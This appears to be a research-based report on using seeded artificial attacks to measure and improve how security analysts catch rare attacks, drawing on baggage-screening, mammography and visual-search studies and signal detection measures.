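In 2005, Hofer and Schwaninger measured how consistent screeners' detection scores were in two groups. Among 333 screeners of cabin baggage, who saw a projected threat in about one bag in 50, hit rates on odd and even days correlated at only 0.19 over one month and 0.33 over seven. Among 74 screeners of checked baggage, scores correlated at 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six.

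The images probably explain much of this difference. The cabin screeners caught nearly everything, so their scores had little room to differ. The software also placed each threat in whatever bag came along, which made some threats much harder than others by chance. For checked baggage, police experts had chosen 64 bombs to represent the different types, and X-ray specialists had paired each one with eight bags of varying difficulty. Hofer and Schwaninger recommended pooling data over long periods and using a large library of representative threats. They also suggested considering whether to drop the easiest and hardest items. Dropping them would help separate good screeners from weak ones, but an attacker may well choose one of the hardest items.

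Twenty years later, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) used a much larger dataset to get a clearer idea of how many projected threats a reliable measurement requires. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, they analysed 1.2 million projected threats seen by 728 cabin screeners at a European airport over four years. Reliability rose with the number of threats as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. Under this formula, if a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

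Psychologists usually want a reliability of at least 0.7 for comparing groups, and at least 0.8, preferably 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. On average, each screener needed 125 projected threats to reach 0.7, 214 to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9. These numbers roughly doubled over the four years. As the average hit rate rose towards 90% and beyond, screeners' scores became more alike, and in the last half-year nobody had seen enough threats to reach 0.9. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

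Each screener at that airport saw an average of 345 projected threats every six months. To match that for ten analysts, a SOC would have to place about 19 seeds a day. At ten minutes each, they would take more than three hours of work daily. If the SOC used each seed only once, it would need 3,450 seeds every six months.

These figures may not apply directly to a SOC, because reliability depends on how much people differ. The students in Peltier and Becker's letter search differed so much that 27 rare targets each gave a reliability of about 0.8, judging by the spread of their scores. If analysts differ as much, a SOC could learn something useful about each one from a few dozen seeds. Similarly trained analysts are probably closer to the screeners, who differed less.

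A separate test is a more efficient way to judge individuals, since everyone can take it at once and face the same attacks. But attacks have to be common in a short test, so its results, like those of the FAA's tests of screeners, would be a poor measure of how readily an analyst escalates alerts at work.

### A stricter criterion or less skill

If a team's hit rate on seeds falls, the analysts may have become more reluctant to escalate or worse at recognising attacks. The false alarm rate helps distinguish the two. In the airport data from 2005, some cabin screeners almost never flagged bags without a projected threat, while one flagged 19% of them. A screener who catches 85% of threats has a d′ of about 3.1 if their false alarm rate is 2%, but about 1.9 if it is 19%.

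Airports often can't calculate the false alarm rate properly. The system that Buser and colleagues studied recorded only total counts of rejected bags, and many of those bags were correctly rejected for breaking the rules on liquids or electronics. SOCs are better placed because a colleague normally investigates each escalated alert and finds out whether it was harmless. The SOC can subtract the real attacks from the count of escalations and treat every closed alert as harmless. This is slightly wrong because some closed alerts are missed attacks, but when attacks make up 1.9% of the queue, it barely changes the false alarm rate.

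The SOC can then put the hit rate on seeds and the false alarm rate on ordinary alerts into the formulas for d′ and c. The next table shows the results for one team at three points in time, using invented numbers. The last column is explained below.

| | Hit rate on seeds | False alarm rate | d′ | c | dₐ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Stricter criterion | 58% | 3.6% | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
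| Less skill | 58% | 16% | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

In both of the later cases, the team misses 42% of seeds. If false alarms have fallen, the analysts have mainly become stricter, and the remedy is to change what they are told or rewarded for. If false alarms have stayed the same, the analysts have lost skill and need training or better information. In the last row, c is 0.4 because the attacks now look more like harmless alerts to the analysts, which moves the midpoint from which c is measured, and not because the analysts want more evidence than before.

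Most of the uncertainty in d′ comes from the hit rate, because the false alarm rate is based on hundreds of alerts a day and the hit rate on far fewer seeds. With a false alarm rate of 16%, 18 hits in 20 seeds are compatible with a d′ from 1.5 to 2.9, and 90 hits in 100 seeds with a d′ from 1.9 to 2.6. The false alarm rate can also change when a noisy new detection rule alters the mix of harmless alerts. The SOC could avoid this by measuring false alarms on harmless seeds and keeping their difficulty constant.

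The measure d′ also assumes that harmless items and targets vary equally in how suspicious they look. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) tested this by asking 31 airport screeners to judge some bags as usual and to pass others only if they recognised every object as harmless. The analysis excluded ten screeners who barely changed their behaviour. With the second instruction, the other 21 caught more of the threats they knew from training (90%, up from 79%) and raised more false alarms (25%, up from 9%). Their d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01, although an instruction to be more suspicious should not have made them worse at recognising threats.

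In a second experiment, 124 screeners rated their confidence in each of 128 decisions, which shows how hits and false alarms would change with the criterion. The ratings implied that harmless bags varied only about half as much as bags with threats. This is plausible because some threats are obvious and others almost invisible. An alternative measure allows for the difference:

dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) × (z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate))

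In this formula, z is the inverse of Φ, as in d′, and s is the spread of the harmless items divided by the spread of the targets. When s = 1, dₐ equals d′. Sterchi and colleagues recommend calculating d′ and also dₐ with s = 0.5.

The table uses s = 0.5, and this choice matters most for the stricter team. If skill is measured by d′, the team's stricter criterion explains all its extra misses. But if s is 0.5, a stricter criterion that cut false alarms to 3.6% would still let the team catch about 72% of seeds, so the rest of the drop to 58% would be lost skill. The value of s for security alerts is unclear. A SOC could estimate it by having analysts record how confident they are in each decision, as the 124 screeners did.

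An analyst who catches every seed has an infinite d′ by the usual formula. Sterchi and colleagues avoided this with a standard correction that adds half a hit and one trial, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21, or 98%.

### Filter misses and human misses

If seeds enter before an AI filter that escalates 97% of attacks, and stricter analysts recognise 58% of the attacks they receive, the SOC catches 0.97 × 0.58, or 56%, of the seeds. Out of 100 seeds, the filter closes three and the analysts close about 41.

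The split shows whether to spend money on the filter or the analysts. In this case, a perfect filter would raise the overall hit rate only to 58%, while analysts who went back to catching 84% would raise it to 81%. Another SOC could have nearly the same total for the opposite reason. If its filter passed only 60% of attacks and its analysts caught 95% of those, it would catch 57%, and training the analysts could add at most three points.

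The split between filter misses and analyst misses is also uncertain. If the filter closes three of 100 seeds, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 8%. If analysts catch 56 of the remaining 97, their true hit rate could be between 48% and 67%. The SOC can narrow the first range by running more seeds through a copy of the filter, which takes none of the analysts' time.

The calculation also works only if the analysts' rate comes from seeds that the filter escalated. The filter may already have closed many of the subtle attacks that people tend to miss, so multiplying its hit rate by a rate measured on a general set of attacks would count some of those attacks as misses twice.

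### How far seeds resemble real attacks

A precise hit rate on seeds can still be a poor estimate of the hit rate on real attacks, because it depends heavily on which seeds the SOC chooses. Schwaninger, Bolfing and colleagues (2008), in *The Impact of Image Based Factors and Training on Threat Detection Performance*, tested 200 screeners at five European sites with threats in bags of varying difficulty. Features of the images, such as the threat's angle and how much other objects covered it, accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well screeners detected threats.

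Attackers can widen the gap further by choosing a technique that no seed has imitated. In the experiment with different instructions, half of the threats were in the airport's training system and half were new to the screeners. Working as usual, the 21 screeners caught 79% of the familiar threats but only 58% of the new ones. Eye-tracking data from 18 of them showed that they looked at new threats about as often as familiar ones, so they missed new threats mostly because they didn't recognise them.

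Recognisable seeds can also inflate the score. Unrealistic threat images probably do this at airports, although *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* concludes that threat image projection still works for comparing screeners.

Buser and colleagues checked TIP scores against covert tests, in which people try to carry real prohibited items through a checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of 1,184 tests, lower than their hit rate on projected threats. A TIP score one standard deviation higher went with about 1.5 times the odds of detection in the covert tests, which would take a screener from 79% to about 85%. An earlier study of TIP and covert tests found a modest correlation in one set of data and none in another. Each screener had only about 2.5 covert tests on average, so the tests can show whether TIP scores are meaningful in general, but not whether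 one person's score is right.

The nearest equivalent for a SOC is an unannounced intrusion by hired testers, but few organisations could afford enough of these to calculate a hit rate. Past incidents are a cheaper check. The SOC can rebuild old, confirmed attacks from the records available when the first alert appeared, and mix them with its ordinary seeds. Analysts who worked on an incident should not review the rebuilt version. If the team catches 84% of the ordinary seeds but only 70% of the past incidents, the ordinary seeds are too easy.

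The SOC would need about 141 past incidents and as many ordinary seeds to detect a gap of that size reliably. At the Illinois centre, only seven successful attacks in five years set off a relevant alert. A security provider with many customers might collect enough incidents, but a single organisation could detect only a very large gap.

The SOC could instead check how analysts first responded to the alerts from each past incident, which requires no rebuilding. This would probably overstate the team's performance, because the records contain only attacks that somebody eventually discovered. Rebuilt incidents have the same weakness, since the attacks that nobody found were probably harder to recognise. Even if a team catches past incidents as often as ordinary seeds, it may catch a smaller share of the real attacks it faces.

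## Whether seeding reduces misses

Five seeds a day are enough to measure a team's hit rate within weeks. Seeding might also raise the hit rate if analysts miss attacks partly because attacks are rare, since adding artificial attacks makes them less rare. Researchers have tried this with volunteers, cytologists and airport screeners, and the extra hits usually came with more false alarms.

### Bursts of common targets

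Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried seven ways of countering the low-prevalence effect in their 2007 paper, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*. These included making people answer more slowly, having them search in pairs and showing them displays with several targets. According to Peltier and Becker, the only method that raised detection was the burst, a short run of items in which targets are common.

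Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe a procedure in which volunteers practised on 300 simulated baggage X-rays at 50% prevalence, then searched 1,000 at 2%, with no feedback. Ten times during the search, they saw a burst of 40 X-rays, half of which contained a target, and learned after each answer whether it was correct.

The volunteers' miss rate was no higher in the 2% stretches than in the bursts. But they also raised more false alarms, and d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had lowered their criterion without making them better at recognising targets. Caruso and colleagues think people judged how common targets were from the bursts, the only time they got feedback, and kept expecting targets afterwards.

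The remedy took a lot of extra work. If the bursts were in addition to the 1,000 X-rays, people judged 40% more images than the task required, and targets made up about 16% of the images they saw.

Two later studies tried bursts on professionals. In 2011 Evans and colleagues had cytologists in Boston and South Wales judge pictures of cells from cervical screening. The Boston group missed 17% of the abnormal cells at 50% prevalence and 30% at 2% or 5% prevalence. The South Wales group saw different pictures, and their miss rate rose from 27% to 42%. According to Chen and Howe, a burst made cytologists more willing to report abnormal cells, during the burst and in the low-prevalence pictures that followed, and also raised their d′.

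Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested 125 newly trained American airport screeners as part of their final evaluation. The screeners first judged three sets of simulated bags, with threats in 5% or fewer of the bags and no feedback. They then judged a set with threats in 50% of the bags and feedback, followed by another low-prevalence set. They did better in the last set than in the first three, with a lower criterion and, according to Chen and Howe, a higher d′. Because the 50% set always came fourth, practice could explain part of the gain.

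Chen and Howe suggest that bursts raise d′ only in tasks where rarity had lowered it. Rarity had lowered d′ for the cytologists and the screeners, but not for the volunteers in 2007. Since rarity usually doesn't change d′, a SOC should not count on seeds to make its analysts better at telling attacks from benign alerts. It can more safely expect seeds to make analysts more willing to escalate.

### Added targets in place of a second reader

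Breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria uses double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and a third decides if they disagree. Chen and Howe wanted to know whether the second reader's time would be better spent on artificial cases. In their alternative, one person read each image, which halved everyone's load. Readers then spent much of the time saved on added images that always contained a target, and they got feedback only on those.

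The readers were mostly students with no training in mammography. In the first experiment, they looked for a faint T in visual noise and had to ignore a similar L, which stood in for a benign lump. The T appeared in 4% of the ordinary images. Added targets raised prevalence to 44%, which takes about 71 of them for every 100 ordinary images.

Chen and Howe scored only the ordinary images. The odds were about 9 to 1 that adding targets produced a higher hit rate than double reading, and about 6 to 1 that it also produced a higher false alarm rate. The odds that it produced a higher d′ were only about 3 to 1, which is weak evidence. Readers who saw the added targets took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had no target, compared with 13.5 seconds in double reading, so they had apparently also raised their quitting threshold.

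The second experiment used fuzzy white discs as tumours and sharp-edged discs as benign lumps, which were harder to tell from the background. The hit rate probably rose again, but the false alarm rate nearly tripled, to about 20%. The probability that d′ rose was slightly below 50%. Chen and Howe advised against trying the method in a clinic.

A SOC might weigh the same results differently because it rarely has enough analysts for two to read every alert. It would benefit if one reader could find as many targets as two. But Chen and Howe did not test a single reader without added targets, so their experiments cannot show how much the added targets improved on ordinary practice.

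The review rules also differed. In double reading, one reviewer settled each disagreement. With added targets, a second reviewer checked whatever the first had rejected, and either could confirm it. A second chance at confirmation would produce more hits and more false alarms even if the added targets had no effect. Each experiment also had only 14 readers, and 13 of them worked under both arrangements.

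The laboratory work closest to seeding is by Becker and colleagues, who scattered probe trials through a search for rare targets. Each probe contained a known target and gave feedback, and the probes reduced the low-prevalence effect. Scattering is more useful to a SOC than a concentrated burst because single seeds can arrive unannounced, while everyone on a shift would notice 20 attacks in an hour.

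### Decoys

Wolfe's team also tried decoys in 2007, adding frequent targets to raise overall prevalence while the target of interest stayed rare. According to Chen and Howe, when people were looking for any tool, including a common tool improved the hit rate for a rare one. A water bottle in 44% of the X-rays did not improve the hit rate for a gun that appeared in 1%. Peltier and Becker leave out the tool result when they summarise the 2007 paper, which may mean that the benefit was small.

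Seeds should therefore help most with attacks that analysts see as the same kind as the seeds. It is hard to guess how analysts group attacks. They may treat every use of a stolen password as one category, or they may put an impossible-travel alert and a suspicious new administrator account in separate categories. If a SOC seeds only malware, its hit rate on stolen passwords may not improve.

Seeding some kinds of attack might make analysts miss more of the others. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, cite an experiment in which people searched baggage for two kinds of threat at once. This was harder than looking for one kind, and harder still when one was rarer than the other. If a SOC seeds some kinds of attack heavily, the unseeded kinds become relatively rarer, even though they occur as often as before.

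### Second readers

Two people might catch what one misses, but the evidence conflicts. In the 2007 experiments, a pair of searchers missed no fewer targets than the better of the two would have missed alone, because both tended to miss the same ones. In *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search*, Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips found that pairs missed significantly fewer cancers than single readers in a laboratory mammogram task. Wolfe et al. (2024) found that most errors in searches for a T among Ls were random. If errors in real work are random too, a second reader could catch many of them.

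Real screening data suggest that two readers' misses partly overlap. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms that two radiologists read independently. The first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers added 82, but 530 more healthy women were recalled for tests. If the first readers missed 30% of the cancers, as the radiologists in the American clinic did, they missed 264. The second readers found 31% of those, compared with about 70% if the two readers' misses had been unrelated. This is only a rough estimate of the overlap, because the 30% comes from a small sample at a different hospital.

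An alert would be hard for two analysts for the same reasons, such as a missing log or a quiet day in their shared office. Both would also have seen months of harmless alerts, which would have raised their criteria for calling an alert an attack.

### Rewards, false feedback and enforced care

In theory, rewards can have the same effect as seeds. For an analyst with d′ = 2 who weighs errors perfectly, making a missed attack count 2.2 times as heavily against a false alarm as before would lower c from 0.8 to 0.4. In practice, people respond less predictably. Hadjipanayi and colleagues recruited 36 people online for each experiment. Participants looked for three possible targets of differing rarity and earned points towards a £25 lottery. They missed fewer of the rare targets when these earned more points than when all targets earned the same, but rarity still affected performance more than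 the points did. In one earlier study, rewards restored detection of rare targets, but two others contradicted that result.

A SOC can reward catches and penalise misses only if it knows about them, and among closed alerts, those are mostly seeds. A reward scheme therefore needs some seeds too, though perhaps no more than measurement does. Each analyst would see so few seeds that an individual bonus would mostly reward luck, so a team bonus makes more sense.

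In *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search*, Schwark, Sandry and colleagues (2012) told people that they had missed targets when they hadn't. These people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, much as people do after a burst. Participants whom Kunar's team misled about mammograms reported too many cancers. A manager who lied to analysts about their misses would also lose their trust as soon as one of them checked. With seeding, managers can truthfully tell analysts which attacks they missed, even though those attacks were staged.

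Slowing people down helps only in easy searches. Chen and Howe report that an enforced delay removed hasty "no" answers in simple displays, but that in difficult searches people took longer and still missed as many targets. Showing one half of an image before the other did not help either. Letting people correct their answers also helps mostly in easy searches. Chen and Howe made readers confirm each answer, and readers changed 3% to 5% of them, so accidental responses are unlikely to explain the differences they found.

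Two ideas that take less work deserve a trial. Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite a study in which a group missed fewer rare targets when different people looked for different kinds than when everyone looked for all of them. SOCs could divide alerts among analysts by type of attack. The other idea comes from *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, which reports three experiments with about 40 adults each. Instead of saying whether a target was present, participants picked the item most like the target in every display, including those with no target, and the low-prevalence effect shrank greatly.

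An analyst could similarly pick the most suspicious of every 20 alerts and send it for a second look, which would be 25 alerts a day from a queue of 500. With d′ = 2, the analyst would pick the attack about 56% of the time when a batch contained one. That is slightly below the 58% a strict analyst would catch at c = 0.8, so the method would not improve that analyst's results. It would keep them from getting worse, because the number of alerts sent on would no longer depend on how willing the analyst was to flag one.

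### The cost in an alert queue

In the earlier example of an AI system that contains most attacks itself, analysts read about 500 harmless alerts and 0.7 attacks a day. If seeding lowers their criterion from 0.8 to 0.4 while d′ stays at 2, the hit rate rises from 58% to 73%, and false escalations rise from 18 to 40 a day.

For this team, the higher hit rate means catching about one more attack every ten days, with colleagues investigating about 220 more harmless alerts in that time. In the fuller queue, where the AI contains no attacks itself and 9.7 a day reach the analysts, the same change catches about 1.4 more attacks a day, with about 16 extra false escalations for each. Loosening the criterion adds far fewer false escalations per extra attack caught where attacks are less rare, although the low-prevalence effect is probably worse where they are rarer.

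Reviewing the seeds also takes time. Raising prevalence to 10% in a queue of 500 harmless alerts takes about 55 seeds a day. The fuller queue needed only 46 because it already held nearly ten attacks. At ten minutes each, the 55 seeds take about nine hours, more than one analyst's working day. Over the ten days it takes to catch one more attack, the team spends about 92 hours on seeds. If it uses each seed once, it needs nearly 14,000 a year, and someone has to make each one match the records for the day it is used.

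Measurement is far cheaper, since five seeds a day take only 50 minutes.

The next table compares the options for the 500 alerts, using the same d′ of 2 throughout.

| | Attacks caught | False escalations a day | Extra alerts to read a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst per alert, c = 0.8 | 58% | 18 | 0 |
| One analyst per alert, c = 0.4, with seeds | 73% | 40 | 55 |
| Two analysts per alert, c = 0.8, unrelated errors | 82% | 35 | 500 |
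| Two analysts per alert, c = 0.8, identical errors | 58% | 18 | 500 |

The two-analyst rows assume that an alert goes forward if either analyst escalates it. Two analysts whose errors were unrelated would make fewer errors of both kinds than the seeded team, but they would double the reading. The mammogram results suggest that real pairs would fall between the last two rows.

The second row's assumption that 55 seeds would move c by 0.4 may be optimistic. Schwark and colleagues think people raise their criterion at low prevalence because they try to make about as many misses as false alarms. If analysts do this, and hear about every missed seed and every false escalation but never about the real attacks they miss, c should settle where missed seeds equal false escalations. At c = 0.8 with 55 seeds, the team would hear of about 23 missed seeds and 18 false escalations a day. The two counts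 would be equal at a c of about 0.7, where the hit rate is 61%. For them to be equal at 0.4, the team would need about 147 seeds a day, or 24 hours of work.

With five seeds a day, the same team hears of two missed seeds and 18 false escalations. Two misses would do little to offset that many false alarms, so seeds placed for measurement probably leave the criterion roughly where it was. Analysts may not balance their errors this way, and one missed attack may affect them more than ten false alarms. But the calculation shows why the volume of feedback could matter as much as the prevalence.

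### How long the benefit lasts

A SOC's costs also depend on how often it has to repeat the high-prevalence burst. Chen and Howe cite earlier searches in which the effect of a burst wore off within a few dozen trials, which is why they kept prevalence high throughout their own experiments. Wolfe (2022) found a longer-lasting effect in *How one block of trials influences the next*.

Wolfe's 803 participants used a phone app to judge whether photographs of skin marks showed melanoma or harmless moles. Each block had 80 photographs, of which 20% or 50% showed melanoma. In some blocks participants got feedback after every answer, and in others they got none. They could do up to four blocks a day for six days, which gave Wolfe 2,080 pairs of consecutive blocks to analyse.

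People were more willing to say "melanoma" after a block with feedback at 50% prevalence, and less willing after one at 20%. Blocks without feedback had no clear influence on the next block, and d′ hardly changed after any type of block. The shifts were as large in the second half of the following block as in the first, and they did not shrink when hours or days passed between blocks. Medical students, who did best at the task, showed the same pattern.

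This task resembles triage more than most searches do, because each photograph shows one thing to classify. But the result shows only that the effect lasts for 80 decisions, less than two days' work for an analyst who reads 50 alerts a day. Even at their rarest, melanomas appeared in 20% of the photographs. Wolfe points out that both blocks used the same task, and asks whether a training session would affect work in the field.

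If the effect carries over, a weekly burst might take less time than daily seeds. A burst of 40 alerts takes 38 minutes if each is as quick to judge as an email in Bono's trial, so a team of ten would spend about six hours a week, compared with 46 hours on 55 seeds a day for five days. At ten minutes an alert, the bursts would take 67 hours, more than the daily seeds. Bursts can use recorded attacks outside the live queue, so nobody has to fit the attacks into the day's records.

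Feedback made people stricter in the 20% blocks and looser in the 50% blocks, and Wolfe infers that it must leave the criterion unchanged at some prevalence in between. That prevalence is unknown for analysts, but a session with one attack in ten alerts and feedback after each alert could make them stricter than no session would. Giving feedback only on seeded attacks, as with the added targets in Chen and Howe's experiments, avoids this problem.

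### Whether analysts would respond in the same way

The change in criterion is the result most likely to carry over to alert review, because studies have found it with letters, baggage, cells, road clips and skin photographs, and among professionals as well as students. Seeding would also let analysts learn of some of their misses, which they seldom do now.

Seeding may also improve analysts' skill, though this is less certain. Dutt and colleagues found that beginners trained on many network threats became better at recognising them than those who had seen few. Seeds could similarly help new analysts, or experienced ones who have never seen a particular technique. But an isolated training system could supply the same examples with less trouble, so this is a weak reason to put them in the live queue.

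The effect of seeding also depends on how closely harmless alerts resemble attacks. Chen and Howe found that adding targets did the least harm when the background rarely resembled a target, but nearly tripled false alarms when it often did. An AI filter removes the alerts that are easiest to dismiss, so the harmless ones that reach analysts are more likely to resemble attacks. Seeding a filtered queue would therefore probably cause more false escalations for any gain in hits than seeding the raw stream.

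Seeding can still have an effect when people know about it. Chen and Howe told the readers in their study that they had added many targets, and explained why, because a clinic could not have deceived its radiologists. The readers' criterion still dropped. This fits the road-hazard and burning-building experiments, in which people relied more on their own experience than on warnings.

But Chen and Howe's added targets looked exactly like the others, so readers could not treat them differently. Analysts who can recognise seeds could treat them differently from real attacks, and the hit rate would then rise for seeds but stay the same for real attacks.

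A SOC could test seeding on its own staff by randomly assigning half of its analysts to a heavy programme of seeds and giving the other half only enough seeds to measure their performance. Both halves would also judge the same test attacks, of kinds the heavy programme never used, so that familiarity could not inflate the scores. Each half would have to judge about 157 of these attacks to tell a hit rate of 58% from one of 73%. At five a day across the whole team, that would take 63 working days, or longer if the analysts differ much from one another. The SOC would need to count false escalations in both halves over the same period, because telling analysts to escalate more would also raise the hit rate.
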